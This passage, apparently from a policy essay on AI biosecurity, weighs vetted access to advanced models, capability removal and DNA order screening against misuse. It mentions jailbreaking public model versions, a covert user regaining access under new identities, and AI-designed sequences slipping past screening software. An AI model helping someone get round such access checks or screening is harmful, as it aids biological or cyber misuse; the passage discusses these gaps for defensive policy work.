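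A constant lag between open-weight models and the best models also becomes less useful as progress speeds up. If open-weight models stay six months behind while the best models improve twice as fast, defenders still get six months' notice but must prepare for twice as large a jump in ability. Better models should help defenders with software, but much less with building factories, running clinical trials or getting hospital managers to approve a new system.

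### Vetted access and controls on materials

Under vetted access, the provider gives the full model only to customers it has checked, which keeps a capability from the public without removing it. NTI reports that companies are already concentrating their most advanced biology tools in such programmes. SecureBio's tests include questions that a model should answer for verified researchers but refuse to answer for the public.

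After its five cases, Anthropic concluded that vetted access was the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably identify a specialist's intent. Unlike removal, vetting lets approved virologists use these capabilities. It could also have applied to the toxin researchers, whose work was too close to medicine for the classifiers to block.

But vetting can approve a credible scientist who works for a dangerous employer. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so they could have passed an interview without lying. The covert platform also regained access with new identities, so vetting is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Vetting does nothing to prevent misuse of open-weight models, whereas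 removal at least means users have to restore the capability first.

A closed-model provider can offer a public version that lacks the dangerous knowledge and a full version for vetted users. Jailbreaking the public version would then achieve much less, though the provider would still have to protect the full version's weights from theft.

Unlike removal, controls on materials don't depend on which model an attacker used, or on whether the attacker used one at all. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a customer who learned everything from an unfiltered open-weight model. In the formula for P, screening lowers m and removal lowers k, so if each halves its term, P falls to a quarter of its original value. For biology, materials controls are probably the better single investment, since one developer releasing an unfiltered model can't undo them.

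Screening orders for dangerous materials also has gaps. Researchers from several universities have warned that AI models can design genetic sequences that get past screening software, according to Bettelheim and Owens. Removing what a model knows about evading screening might help, if developers could do it, but a model that understood the biology well enough might work it out. A state can avoid screening by making its own materials. Screening orders can't prevent cyberattacks either, because an attacker needs little more than a computer, so defenders have to rely on fixing software flaws before an unprotected model finds them.
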